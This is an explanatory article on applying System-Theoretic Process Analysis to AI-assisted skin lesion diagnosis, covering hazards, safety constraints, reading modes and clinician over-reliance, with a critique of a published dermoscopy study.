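# Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis to AI-assisted diagnosis: hazards, unsafe control actions and safety constraints when clinicians work with AI

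## Computer-aided diagnosis and the idea of safety as control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying how a system could harm people before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for complex systems that depend on software, and analysts have since applied it to medicine. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the people or technology responsible for keeping a process within safe limits did not do so. This can happen even when every part works as specified. The method suits computer-aided diagnosis well because the software rarely acts on the patient directly. It gives a result to a clinician, who then acts, and much of what can go wrong happens between the result and the action.

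One example illustrates every step of the analysis. A dermatologist examines a pigmented skin lesion, a mole that may be melanoma, a skin cancer that can kill once it spreads. She photographs it through a dermoscope (a magnifier with its own light), and an image classifier returns the label "melanoma" or "benign", a confidence score, and a heat map that colours the areas of the picture that most influenced the result. She then takes a biopsy, books a follow-up visit or discharges the patient. NICE, which advises the health service in England on new treatments and devices, mentions one such product, Moleanalyzer pro, in its assessment *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Moleanalyzer pro gives clinicians additional information when they decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion.

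The closest published analysis is *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp applied STPA to the interaction between a clinician and a dermoscopy classifier that explains its results, excluding data quality, algorithmic failures and the imaging equipment. They identified 12 unsafe actions and 22 ways these could arise, and developed six design guidelines. They built the guidelines into a prototype screen and tested them in part on 40 images, but not yet with clinicians.

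### What the software returns, and when the clinician sees it

Engineers and regulators abbreviate computer-aided diagnosis as CADx to distinguish it from computer-aided detection, or CADe. Under September 2022 guidance on radiology software from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a CADe device directs the clinician's attention to places in an image that may be abnormal. A CADx device goes further by estimating how likely a disease is, giving its type, severity or stage, or recommending an intervention. A program that marks nodules on a lung scan is CADe, but if it also gives a probability of malignancy for each nodule, it is CADx. The dermatologist's classifier is CADx in the same sense.

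Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears.

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM, a skin lesion classifier from the London company Skin Analytics, has a sensitivity of about 98% for skin cancer by the company's own monitoring. According to NICE, 6% of urgent British referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer. A thousand such patients would therefore include about 60 with the disease, and software with that sensitivity would miss one of them, sometimes two, even when working as specified.

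The company also reports that DERM "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". This probably means the share of benign results that are correct, which is a different measure and makes DERM look better. When 94% of patients don't have cancer, about 94% of those cleared by a coin toss would be cancer-free.

How useful such numbers are for judging safety depends on whether and when the clinician sees the software's result. In second reading, the clinician judges the case alone and then consults the software. In the chest X-ray study *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*, nine general physicians and nine radiologists each drew boxes round any nodules they saw before looking at the software's output and reading the image again. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasound for Pancreatic Disorders*,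 a 2020 review, describes second reading as the most common arrangement at the time.

In concurrent reading, the result is on the screen while the clinician is still forming a view. This may be quicker. An October 2026 meta-analysis on lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, found that on average second reading added 78 seconds per case and concurrent reading saved 11, but neither difference was statistically significant. More importantly for safety, it argues that radiologists who start with the software's marks in view cannot "unsee" them, so they never form an independent first impression. The dermatologist in the example works this way, since her classifier returns its result during the examination.

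In triage, the software sorts incoming cases before a clinician sees them, which determines who is seen soon and by whom. A closely related use is reading without a clinician, where the software's result is final for some patients. DERM can do both. A dermatologist reviews the images of any lesion it labels as cancer or pre-cancer, while a patient whose lesion it labels benign can leave the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. Stanciuc reports that the 18 hospital trusts of South East England began to introduce it in this form in autumn 2026. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider having a clinician check DERM's results until they have confidence in their own procedures. It recommends such a check for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years in which the health service gathers evidence. NICE updated its guidance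 in March 2026 without changing the recommendations.

The meaning of "second reading" varies between specialties. In the English skin cancer service, a "second read" is a clinician's check on the software, whereas in radiology the "second reader" is the software, used after the clinician has read the image. Below, "second reading" always has the radiology meaning.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) warns that software carries risks whether it is the initial or the secondary viewer, and holds the clinician responsible for the diagnosis in both cases. It also warns of automation bias, in which clinicians accept a machine's output without adequate review.

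### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally analyze a system's safety one component at a time. They ask how each component could fail, as in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), estimate how likely each failure is, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the handbook that sets out STPA, accept that this works when components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. But they argue that systems involving many people and a lot of software seldom meet those conditions, because the components affect one another through feedback and their interactions can cause accidents.

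Their best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was to slow its descent with engines and shut them off when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced a brief false signal. The software registered it as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) goes through the sequence part by part: the legs unfolded as planned, the vibration was within the design limits, the sensors sent the signal as required, and the computer shut down the engines as specified.

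The engineers knew that the legs would produce such signals, but nobody wrote this into the software requirements, so the requirements were wrong. One can therefore dispute the claim that nothing failed, but this objection is close to Leveson and Thomas's own point. A wrong requirement is not a component and has no failure rate, and testing the software against its requirements would have found no error. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support (2026)*, a recent medical application of STPA, traces accidents of this type to software logic, bad timing, mistaken assumptions between parts of the system, and poor coordination between people and automation. All four could occur in a dermatology clinic.

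STPA is based on an accident model called System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). An accident model is a set of assumptions about why accidents happen, and STAMP's central assumption, as worded in Thomas's slides, is that "losses are caused by inadequate control." Safety therefore means keeping the system's behaviour within certain constraints, such as that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart or that a patient with a melanoma must not go untreated. Component failures are one way control can break down. Control is meant broadly and includes a locked valve, a clinic's procedures, a regulator's approval and the fear of a lawsuit.

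### The dermatologist as a controller

In STAMP, every controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The feedback informs the controller's process model, which is its representation of the process at that moment. When the controller is a person, analysts usually call this a mental model. A decision rule then selects control actions based on the model.

The dermatologist is a controller, and the process she controls is the care of the patient's lesion. Her control actions are ordering a biopsy, scheduling follow-up and discharging the patient. Her feedback is what she sees through the dermoscope, the patient's account of how the mole has changed and, since the clinic bought the classifier, its label, score and heat map. Her mental model includes beliefs about the lesion and about how far she can rely on the classifier for a lesion like this one. Her rule might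 be to biopsy whenever she cannot exclude melanoma.

Thomas borrows from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby four conditions that any controller must meet. It needs a goal, the means to act on the process, a way to observe the state of the process, and a model of it. The dermatologist has the goal and the means, but her ability to observe is weaker than it looks. When she takes a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue and she learns whether she was right, but when she discharges a patient, she finds out only if the patient comes back. She therefore learns of unnecessary biopsies within days or weeks, while a missed melanoma may surface years later, perhaps in another hospital. The same gap affects her belief about the classifier, because a wrong "benign" that she accepted looks the same to her as a right one.

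Poor feedback can make competent people act badly. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although they were the same pedals as in the real aircraft. The cause was the simulator's software, which did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals would not have corrected the software.

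The reading mode determines how the control loop is arranged. In second reading, the dermatologist forms a belief about the lesion before seeing the classifier's output, and the two can disagree. In concurrent reading, the output helps to form that belief. If the clinic lets the software discharge patients on its own, the classifier becomes the controller for those patients and the dermatologist is no longer in the loop.

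Suppose the supplier has specified a sensitivity of 98% for the classifier and tests have confirmed it. A patient comes in with one of the 2% of melanomas that it misses. The label "benign", a score of 91% and a heat map appear on the screen within two seconds of the photograph, as specified. The dermatologist examines the lesion, reviews the output and records a decision, as the clinic's procedure requires. She notices an irregular border, but she takes 91% to be the probability that the lesion is harmless. It is only the network's raw output, which nobody has checked against patient outcomes. The heat map highlights the same border, so she concludes that the classifier took it into account and still indicated a benign lesion. But the map shows only which parts of the image the network relied on, not whether its output is correct. She discharges the patient, who returns eight months later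 with a cancer that has spread.

An investigator who checked the classifier, the screen and the clinician separately would find each within specification. Tracing the control loop shows that the dermatologist acted sensibly on a false belief. She formed that belief from feedback that a competent person could easily misread, and no further feedback that might have corrected it was due after the discharge. One could fairly object that she should have trusted her own judgement. STPA does not excuse her mistake, but it requires the analyst to find out why it made sense to her, because the next dermatologist will use the same screen.

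### The four steps

STPA is a procedure for applying this view of accidents before one happens. A related method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, applies the same model to accidents that have already happened. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps, each of which uses the results of the previous step.

| Step | What it produces | An example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose of the analysis | The losses to prevent, the boundary of the system, its hazards, and constraints that rule the hazards out | Loss: a patient dies of melanoma. Hazard: a patient with a melanoma has neither treatment nor a planned follow-up |
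| 2. Model the control structure | A diagram of the controllers, their control actions and their feedback | The dermatologist decides on biopsy, follow-up or discharge; the dermoscope and the classifier supply feedback |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | A list of control actions, each with the context in which it leads to a hazard | The dermatologist discharges a patient whose lesion is a melanoma |
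| 4. Identify loss scenarios | Accounts of why an unsafe action would occur, or why a safe one would have no effect | She takes the classifier's score for the probability that the lesion is harmless |

In STPA, a loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept, such as a death or a leak of patient data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, instead defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Under the STPA definition, a wrong label from the classifier is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, so it belongs in step 4.

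In step 3, whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context. Discharge is the right decision for most people with a mole, and becomes unsafe only when the lesion is malignant. A control action can lead to a hazard if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Analysts then rewrite each unsafe control action as a constraint on the controller, such as "the dermatologist must not discharge a patient whose lesion is a melanoma". This constraint doesn't help her as an instruction, because she would already follow it if she could tell which lesions were melanomas. In step 4, analysts therefore look for what could prevent her from telling. They also look for what could stop a correct decision from taking effect, such as the loss of a biopsy sample.

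The analyst uses the scenarios to derive requirements for the software, changes to the screen, clinic procedures, training and test cases, and can trace each of them back to the loss it is meant to prevent. The steps do not have to be followed strictly in order. If an unsafe action fits none of the hazards, the analyst has usually missed a hazard in step 1 and goes back to add it. Doing the procedure well takes practice, and Thomas estimates that proper training requires about 40 hours of hands-on instruction.

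## Choosing the team, the boundary, the losses and the hazards

The first step of STPA produces only a page or two, but every unsafe control action and scenario the team later finds has to trace back to it. If a hazard is badly worded, the team can spend months on the wrong question. The quality of the wording depends largely on who writes it.

### The team and the hours

Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team with different kinds of expertise, guided by a facilitator who knows the method but doesn't have to know the system. In one of their examples, a factory was introducing a highly automated process. The facilitator was a master's student trained in STPA who knew little about the process. The rest of the eight-member team were experts in its engineering, operation or maintenance and knew nothing about STPA. They met as a group only twice, for less than three hours each time. The student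 did the remaining work with individual experts or small groups, and the analysis took three weeks and about 300 person-hours.

Designers know the system best, but Leveson and Thomas warn that designers may take the analysis as criticism and insist that an unsafe action is impossible or that the design already prevents it. Testers make good team members because they are used to doubting specifications. People who use the system every day are also good to include, because most teams spend more time learning how the system works than on STPA itself.

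Medical teams often lack some of these people. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 hazard analyses. Six used STPA and most used FMEA. Physicists took part in 92% of the analyses and physicians in 75%, but only a third had a facilitator. In eight studies, physicists were the only radiotherapy profession on the team. Hagiwara and colleagues, who all work at engineering institutes, likewise describe no clinical team in their dermoscopy analysis, although they acknowledge that the method requires detailed knowledge of clinical workflows.

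*A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) is a better model. It applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine that a large public hospital had recently installed. The machine delivers radiation in a spiral around the patient, takes an X-ray image every few seconds and adjusts the beam as the tumour moves. Two medical physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital formed the clinical team, and they brought in radiation oncologists and others when needed. A separate STPA team of four medical physicists led the analysis, mostly through online meetings.

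The two teams chose the boundary, losses and hazards together. The STPA team then drafted the control structure, the unsafe control actions (UCAs) and the scenarios, and the clinical team reviewed each draft. Both teams worked on the countermeasures, which the clinical team would carry out. This arrangement spares clinicians most of the paperwork but leaves them the decisions that require clinical judgement. The STPA team started in STAMP Workbench and switched midway to Capella, an open-source modelling program with an STPA add-on, because it connected the parts of the analysis better. The clinicians worked from spreadsheets and text documents.

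After defining four losses and 12 hazards, the teams identified 21 control actions, 108 UCAs and 595 scenarios. In one UCA, a therapist loads a treatment plan without entering the patient's tracking settings. She may believe that the default settings are suitable, or a colleague may have recorded the right ones in the wrong place. For closer study, the clinicians selected 61 scenarios that they found interesting because no existing check covered them, they were new with this machine, or they were hard to prevent. The hospital then planned to test how much the settings affect tracking and to give therapists guidance on suitable values. Hindmarsh and colleagues acknowledge that the selection reflects one department's recent experience, so another hospital could not simply adopt it.

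Almost all these teams lack expertise in human factors engineering, the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape the design of what they use. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a thesis supervised by Leveson, argues that analysts without this training may miss critical unsafe interactions between people and technology. She cites evidence that engineers cannot spot such problems simply by being human themselves, though they often think they can. This gap matters a great deal when the analysis is about how a clinician reads a screen.

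A sensible team for the dermatologist's clinic would be two dermatologists who use the classifier, the nurse who takes the photographs, an engineer from the supplier who can explain how the software calculates its score, a human factors specialist and a facilitator. Someone who manages appointments should be available to answer questions, because failing to book a follow-up visit is as dangerous as wrongly discharging a patient.

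Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 person-hours for an analysis like theirs, mostly for the control structure and the scenarios. They base this on judgement rather than a log of their own hours, which included time spent learning the method and two programs. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, spread the work over a year. Their team of four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists (who plan radiation doses) met for an hour a month, and each member worked several more hours between meetings.

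These figures don't support the handbook's claim about how long STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas write that users report needing two or three orders of magnitude less time than with older methods, though they concede they have little carefully collected data. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found published timings of 30 to 258 hours for FMEA in radiotherapy. If STPA were a hundred times faster than the slowest of these, it would take less than three hours. A hospital should expect STPA to take about as long as a thorough FMEA.

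The number of scenarios per UCA gives a rough idea of how thorough an analysis is. The tomotherapy analysis has between five and six. A much smaller STPA in the 2025 review, on decisions during adaptive radiotherapy, has a similar ratio, with 97 scenarios for 18 UCAs. Hagiwara and colleagues' dermoscopy analysis has 22 for 12, or fewer than two each. Counts depend on how finely analysts divide scenarios and UCAs, so the low ratio doesn't prove that anything is missing, but someone judging the dermoscopy analysis should check its scenarios for gaps first.

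### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas treat a system as an abstraction that the analyst chooses, and say the most useful boundary includes whatever the designers can at least partly control. The engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, and may not control how close the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore a hazard, and the wind is part of the environment that may turn it into a loss. In the clinic, how fast a melanoma grows is likewise part of the environment.

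The boundary also depends on who commissions the analysis. A clinic can't retrain the classifier as a supplier can, but it can change how staff take the photographs, when the result appears and what happens to patients after discharge. The tomotherapy teams worked from the hospital's position. They modelled the whole path from the radiation oncologist to the patient and treated the manufacturer's software as a black box, considering its settings but not its algorithms. They left out the wider hospital, the manufacturer and the regulators, which they list as a limitation.

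Hagiwara and colleagues draw a narrower boundary around the clinician and the CADx system. The patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment appear in their diagram only as dotted outlines. They exclude data quality and algorithmic failures, but their UCA-2 is the system giving an incorrect or misleading diagnosis, and they list "algorithmic limitations" as one of four areas of loss scenarios.

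An analyst can, without contradiction, decline to ask why a classifier makes errors and still ask what happens when it does. Any study of over-reliance has to include wrong results, because relying on software that was always right would harm nobody. The difficulty comes in acting on UCA-2. Hagiwara and colleagues assign it to a guideline on communicating the system's status and reliability, which their prototype implements with status indicators and a confidence score. But a confidence score doesn't correct a wrong label, and for the dermatologist who discharged a patient with a melanoma, the score of 91% made the wrong label more convincing. Measures that would reduce the number of wrong labels, such as better training images or a check that the photograph is in focus, fall outside the boundary.

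A narrow boundary has advantages. A small team can finish the work, and most of its findings concern a screen or a working habit that somebody can change. It also leaves room for detail. Hagiwara and colleagues examine what happens when two explanations of the same result conflict, which an analysis of the whole hospital might cover in a line. Sometimes the reason is lack of time. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) limited the boundary of their STPA of clinical software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs so that they could finish within the contract period (*System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*).

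If the boundary is too narrow, problems from outside it can look like the clinician's mistakes. Suppose an update to the camera changes the colours in the photographs, and the classifier begins to label some melanomas "benign" with high scores. If the analysis covers only the dermatologist and the software's output, the obvious explanation for a missed melanoma is that she trusted the output too much, and the obvious remedy is to add another warning to her screen, which may already show several.

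To guard against this while keeping the boundary narrow, a clinic should assume that the classifier may return either label, with any score, for any lesion. It should also record each assumption about what lies outside the boundary and who is responsible for checking it. For example, the clinic may be assuming that its photographs resemble those on which the supplier tested the classifier. If nobody can check this assumption, the boundary is too narrow.

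### What counts as a loss

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each answer into a loss. A loss should not name a component or a cause such as "human error". The team can rank the losses and use the ranking to set priorities throughout the analysis, because it traces every later result to one or more losses. Their example for radiotherapy is a patient "injured or killed from overexposure or undertreatment". In the dermatologist's clinic, the corresponding harms are unnecessary surgery and a melanoma treated too late.

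Hagiwara and colleagues list four losses:

- L-1: a patient comes to harm
- L-2: treatment decisions are late or wrong
- L-3: clinicians lose trust in the CADx system
- L-4: diagnoses are inaccurate or unreliable

L-1, patient harm, is plainly a loss. L-2 and L-4 are mostly steps towards it, since a wrong diagnosis that a colleague corrects the same afternoon may harm nobody. They could still qualify as losses, because STPA accepts any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, and a diagnostic service might regard accurate diagnosis as its whole mission. But mixing outcomes with the steps that lead to them makes the tracing unreliable. Hagiwara and colleagues trace unclear explanations to L-2, L-3 and L-4 but not to L-1, even though incorrect treatment can obviously harm a patient. They trace over-reliance to L-1, L-2 and L-3 but not to L-4, inaccurate diagnosis, which is the first thing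 one would expect it to cause.

L-3 is harder to judge. The handbook's examples of losses include reputation and customer satisfaction, and a supplier does lose something when clinicians stop using its product. But trust in the software is worth protecting only when it is justified. If a classifier performs badly on dark skin, a dermatologist who stops trusting it for those patients is making them safer. If the team counts her distrust as a loss, it will favour measures to regain her trust.

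For safety purposes, it is better to treat lost trust as a cause of harm. Thomas and colleagues do so in one scenario, where the harm is a missed test. A clinician fails to order the recommended test because earlier false alerts have taught her to ignore the system. If the clinic also wants to protect its investment, it can add a loss such as "the clinic abandons a tool that improves its diagnoses", which at least requires evidence that the tool does improve them.

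Broad losses also make an analysis much longer. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise restricting the list to what is unacceptable, not merely undesirable. Yet their own list includes damage to the department's reputation, and all 12 of their hazards lead to it, so that loss does not help separate important hazards from minor ones. Foote and colleagues had a similar loss, "damage to satisfaction or hospital reputation", paired with the hazard of a workflow under stress or delay. They identified 496 UCAs and assigned some to more than one hazard. Of these assignments, 61% were to stress and delay and 36% to incorrect delivery of radiation. Delay can matter clinically in adaptive radiotherapy, because the patient's anatomy may shift while the staff prepare the plan, but a loss worded in terms of satisfaction does not distinguish dangerous delays from annoying ones.

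### Testing the hazards

A hazard must meet three criteria in the handbook. It must be a state or condition of the system, not a cause within one component or a fact about the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. And it must be something to prevent altogether, which rules out "aircraft in flight" because aircraft need to fly. In Leveson and Thomas's formula, a hazard statement contains the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it leads to. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" has the first two parts, and the analyst adds the losses in brackets.

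They also list the mistakes they see most often. Analysts write down a cause, such as a distracted operator, instead of a hazard. They list too many hazards, when seven to ten is usually the limit. They use the word "unsafe" in the hazard, which is circular because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. Analysts used to older methods tend to list equipment failures or deviations from specification, and so overlook dangers that arise when everything works as specified.

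Even good analyses break some of these rules. The tomotherapy list stays within the limit if its four sub-hazards are not counted, but it includes "physical injury" as a hazard, although that is a loss.

The analyst can derive system-level constraints almost mechanically by inverting each hazard. If the hazard is that aircraft violate separation standards, the constraint is that aircraft must keep to them. A constraint should not prescribe a solution at this stage, since that could exclude a better one. The dermoscopy study derives its constraints by inverting its hazards, so any weakness in the hazards carries over to the constraints.

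| Hazard in the dermoscopy study | Constraint | What the hazard describes |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: the clinician relies too heavily on the CADx system | SC-1: the clinician must not rely too heavily on it | A tendency in one controller |
| H-2: algorithm aversion, or rejecting the software's output even where it deserves weight | SC-2: the clinician must avoid algorithm aversion | The opposite tendency in the same controller |
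| H-3: the system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | SC-3: the system must explain its outputs consistently and clearly | The output of one component |
| H-4: communication between clinician and system breaks down | SC-4: communication must be seamless and clear | A fault in the exchange between two components |
| H-5: the clinician's understanding does not match the system's output | SC-5: the clinician's understanding must align with the outputs | A flaw in one controller's mental model |

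All five are worth preventing, and they meet the second criterion because they can lead to harm in a bad enough situation. They do poorly on the first because each describes a problem inside or between the components, which makes it a cause of hazards in the handbook's terms. "Too heavily" is also circular in the same way as "unsafe", because nobody can say how much reliance is too much without first saying what harm it does.

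Hagiwara and colleagues could reply that their system is the interaction between clinician and software, and that over-reliance is a state of that interaction. Analysts are free to choose their system, so this reply is fair, though limited. It also suggests that the problem arose from placing the patient outside the boundary, which left only the clinician and the software to write hazards about.

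SC-5 shows most clearly why this matters. When the classifier labelled a melanoma "benign" and the dermatologist concluded that it was harmless, her understanding aligned with the output, so she satisfied the constraint even though the patient went home with cancer. Hagiwara and colleagues presumably mean that she should understand what the output means, including what the score measures. But that needs to be explicit in the constraint, because designers and testers will work from its wording.

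### Rewriting them around the patient

The remedy is to define the system as the clinic's care of patients with pigmented lesions, and to describe the conditions no patient should end up in. Two losses are enough for the example: a patient dies or suffers serious harm from a melanoma (L-A), or a patient is harmed by an unnecessary procedure (L-B).

| Rewritten hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| H-A: a patient with a melanoma leaves the clinic's care without a biopsy or a planned follow-up [L-A] | SC-A: a patient with a melanoma must not leave care without a biopsy or a planned follow-up |
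| H-B: a patient with a melanoma remains untreated beyond the clinic's time limit [L-A] | SC-B: a patient with a melanoma must receive treatment within that limit |
| H-C: a patient undergoes a biopsy that the findings do not justify [L-B] | SC-C: a patient must undergo a biopsy only when the findings justify it |

A simpler wording of H-C, "A patient with a harmless lesion undergoes a biopsy", would fail the third criterion. Dermatologists have to remove some harmless lesions to find the melanomas among them, so a clinic that prevented every such biopsy would miss cancers.

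None of the three hazards mentions the classifier or the dermatologist's state of mind, and this changes the later steps. An analyst who starts from H-A looks for every way in which a patient with a melanoma could leave care, whereas one who starts from H-1 looks for occasions when the dermatologist accepts a result without enough checking. The ways a patient could leave care include the dermatologist accepting a wrong "benign", overruling a correct "melanoma" or never opening the software, and a receptionist cancelling a follow-up visit without booking another.

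Over-reliance and algorithm aversion move to step 4 of the analysis, where they become two reasons for the same unsafe discharge. This makes it easier to weigh one against the other. If the supplier adds a message urging the dermatologist to question every result, it may well reduce over-reliance and increase aversion. The clinic can't use SC-1 and SC-2 to decide whether that is an improvement. Under H-A, it is an improvement if fewer patients with melanomas leave without a biopsy or follow-up. The clinic can investigate that, though slowly, by comparing its discharges with later cancer diagnoses.

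Rewriting the hazards carries some risk, because H-1 to H-5 put the clinician's psychology on the first page, where it is hard to overlook. A team that starts from H-A has to rediscover it in step 4, and might miss it without a human factors specialist. Leveson and Thomas allow teams to refine a hazard into sub-hazards, and Thomas and colleagues do this for a similar purpose, placing misread data under a broader hazard about the usability of clinical software. The clinic could do the same, or keep the five original hazards as a checklist of causes for step 4.

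Patient-level hazards also allow a second type of constraint, which states what must happen if the hazard occurs. In aviation, if two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. Similarly, if a patient with a melanoma leaves care without a biopsy or follow-up, the clinic must find out and recall the patient in time for treatment to work. SC-1 to SC-5 don't include this type of constraint because they only cover what happens while the dermatologist is using the software.

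## Drawing the control structure of clinician and AI

Step 1 produced constraints on what may happen to a patient. In step 2 the team works out who can enforce each constraint, and with what information. The team records this in a control structure, a diagram whose boxes stand for people, organisations and machines. Each controller has authority over whatever is below it. Arrows pointing down are control actions, arrows pointing up are feedback, and horizontal arrows are other exchanges of information.

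Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in the diagram doesn't guarantee that an instruction will be followed. An arrow from the dermatologist to the appointments desk means only that she can request a follow-up visit. Analysts consider whether anyone books the visit in the later steps. The label on an arrow should describe the instruction rather than how it is sent, so it should be "order biopsy" rather than "electronic form".

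### Building the diagram for the clinic

A team that doesn't know where to start can follow the patient's route. Foote and colleagues drew a process map for each major stage of radiotherapy, then refined the maps into one control structure. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA to AI, suggests a first sketch with only three or four boxes and four or five control actions.

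Leveson and Thomas begin with the controllers and give each one responsibilities, which are the constraints from step 1 broken down into what each controller must do. From the responsibilities they derive the control actions, then the information each controller needs to choose the right action, and finally the feedback that supplies this information. In their example, a computer that must pulse an aircraft's brakes during a skid has to detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speeds. Following this order, the clinic's team first asks what the dermatologist needs to know, then looks at what the software provides.

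| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | What the controller needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | Decide which lesions need a biopsy or follow-up (SC-A, SC-C) | Order a biopsy, schedule follow-up, discharge | How likely the lesion is to be a melanoma, and how far to rely on the classifier | View through the dermoscope, patient's account, classifier's result, pathology report |
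| Nurse | Supply a usable photograph of the right lesion (SC-A) | Take or retake the photograph | Whether the picture is sharp and shows the lesion in question | Camera preview, comments from the dermatologist |
| Appointments staff | Get patients to biopsy, follow-up and treatment in time (SC-A, SC-B) | Book, rebook, remind | Who is due and who did not come | List of open orders and missed visits |
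| Nobody yet | Find patients who went home with a melanoma | Recall the patient | Which discharged patients later had a melanoma | Later diagnoses, including those from other hospitals |

In the diagram, the dermatologist is at the top, with the nurse and the appointments staff below her and the care of the patient's lesion at the bottom. The classifier is next to the patient, and its result goes up to the dermatologist. A fuller diagram would put the hospital, the supplier and the regulator above her. If the team also wants to cover deliberate tampering with the photographs, it has to widen the boundary, as *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does with STPA-Sec, the security version of the method.

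The last row is included because step 1 required the clinic to find and recall patients it had wrongly sent home, and no one in the diagram can do that. Leveson and Thomas recommend checking the responsibilities for such gaps before moving on. This one would be easy to miss in a written procedure, where "the clinic" can be responsible for something even though no one there has the information to do it.

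### The structure in the dermoscopy study

Hagiwara and colleagues draw a smaller structure with three active parts: the clinician, the CADx system and a module within that system that explains the results. They assign six responsibilities, R1 to R6, and define five control actions.

| Responsibility | Controller | Matching control action |
|---|---|---|
| R1: run the CADx system | Clinician | None |
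| R2: request clarification | Clinician | Requests clarification from the system |
| R3: verify the system's output | Clinician | Verifies the diagnosis |
| R4: make the final diagnostic decision | Clinician | Decides, using the output and personal expertise |
| R5: analyse patient data and produce a diagnosis | CADx system | Provides a diagnosis |
| R6: help the clinician understand the result | Explanation module | Provides relevant explanations |

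Another of the handbook's checks is that every responsibility has the control actions it needs. R1 fails this check because running the software is not one of the five actions. The next step therefore has no row for cases where the dermatologist never runs the classifier on a melanoma or runs it on a photograph of the wrong mole.

R3, verifying a diagnosis, isn't strictly speaking a control action, because it changes the clinician's beliefs but does nothing to the patient or the software. Listing it is still useful because it prompts the team to ask what happens if she verifies too little or too late. The clinic could turn it into a real control action by defining it as something observable, such as asking a colleague to look at the lesion or having the nurse retake the photograph.

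Hagiwara and colleagues mark R3 and R6 as the points where a process model may be wrong, for instance because an explanation misleads the clinician or she misinterprets a diagnostic cue. Their narrow boundary also leaves out the feedback she would need to learn whether her decision was right.

They also describe the explanation both as feedback to the clinician and as one of the five control actions. Whether to treat the diagnosis itself as feedback or as a control action is the main modelling choice in step 2.

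### Does the classifier inform or direct?

An AI result is feedback if it informs the dermatologist and a control action if it directs her. Control involves purposeful decisions towards a goal, and usually authority as well. Leveson and Thomas point out that triggering a response is not enough. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the thermometer doesn't control it. Pilots who declare an emergency make air traffic control react, but they can't give it orders. By this test, the classifier in the example provides feedback, because the dermatologist is free to ignore its result.

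Rismani and colleagues show how an AI system's place in the control structure can change without any change to the software. They analysed a model under development in the Netherlands that estimates a premature baby's risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before doctors suspect it. In one drawing, the physician is at the top and receives the alarm as feedback. Her two main control actions are ordering a blood culture and making a diagnosis with a prescription. In the other drawing, the hospital requires physicians to use the system, so it moves above them and its alarm becomes a third control action. The alarm then has its own unsafe control actions. The system may fail to sound it when the risk is high, sound it falsely or late, or sound it so often that physicians stop responding.

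In the dermatologist's clinic, the choice affects where the team finds each problem:

| Event | Classifier drawn as feedback | Classifier drawn as controller |
|---|---|---|
| A melanoma gets the label "benign" | Step 4: a reason for a wrong discharge | Step 3: an unsafe action by the classifier |
| The result arrives after the patient has left | Step 4: late feedback | Step 3: an action given too late |
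| The dermatologist discharges a patient despite a correct "melanoma" | Step 3: an unsafe action by the dermatologist | Step 3 as well, and step 4: an instruction not carried out |
| The dermatologist accepts a wrong "benign" because a clinic rule tells her to | Easy to miss, because she appears free to choose | Step 4: she followed an instruction from above |

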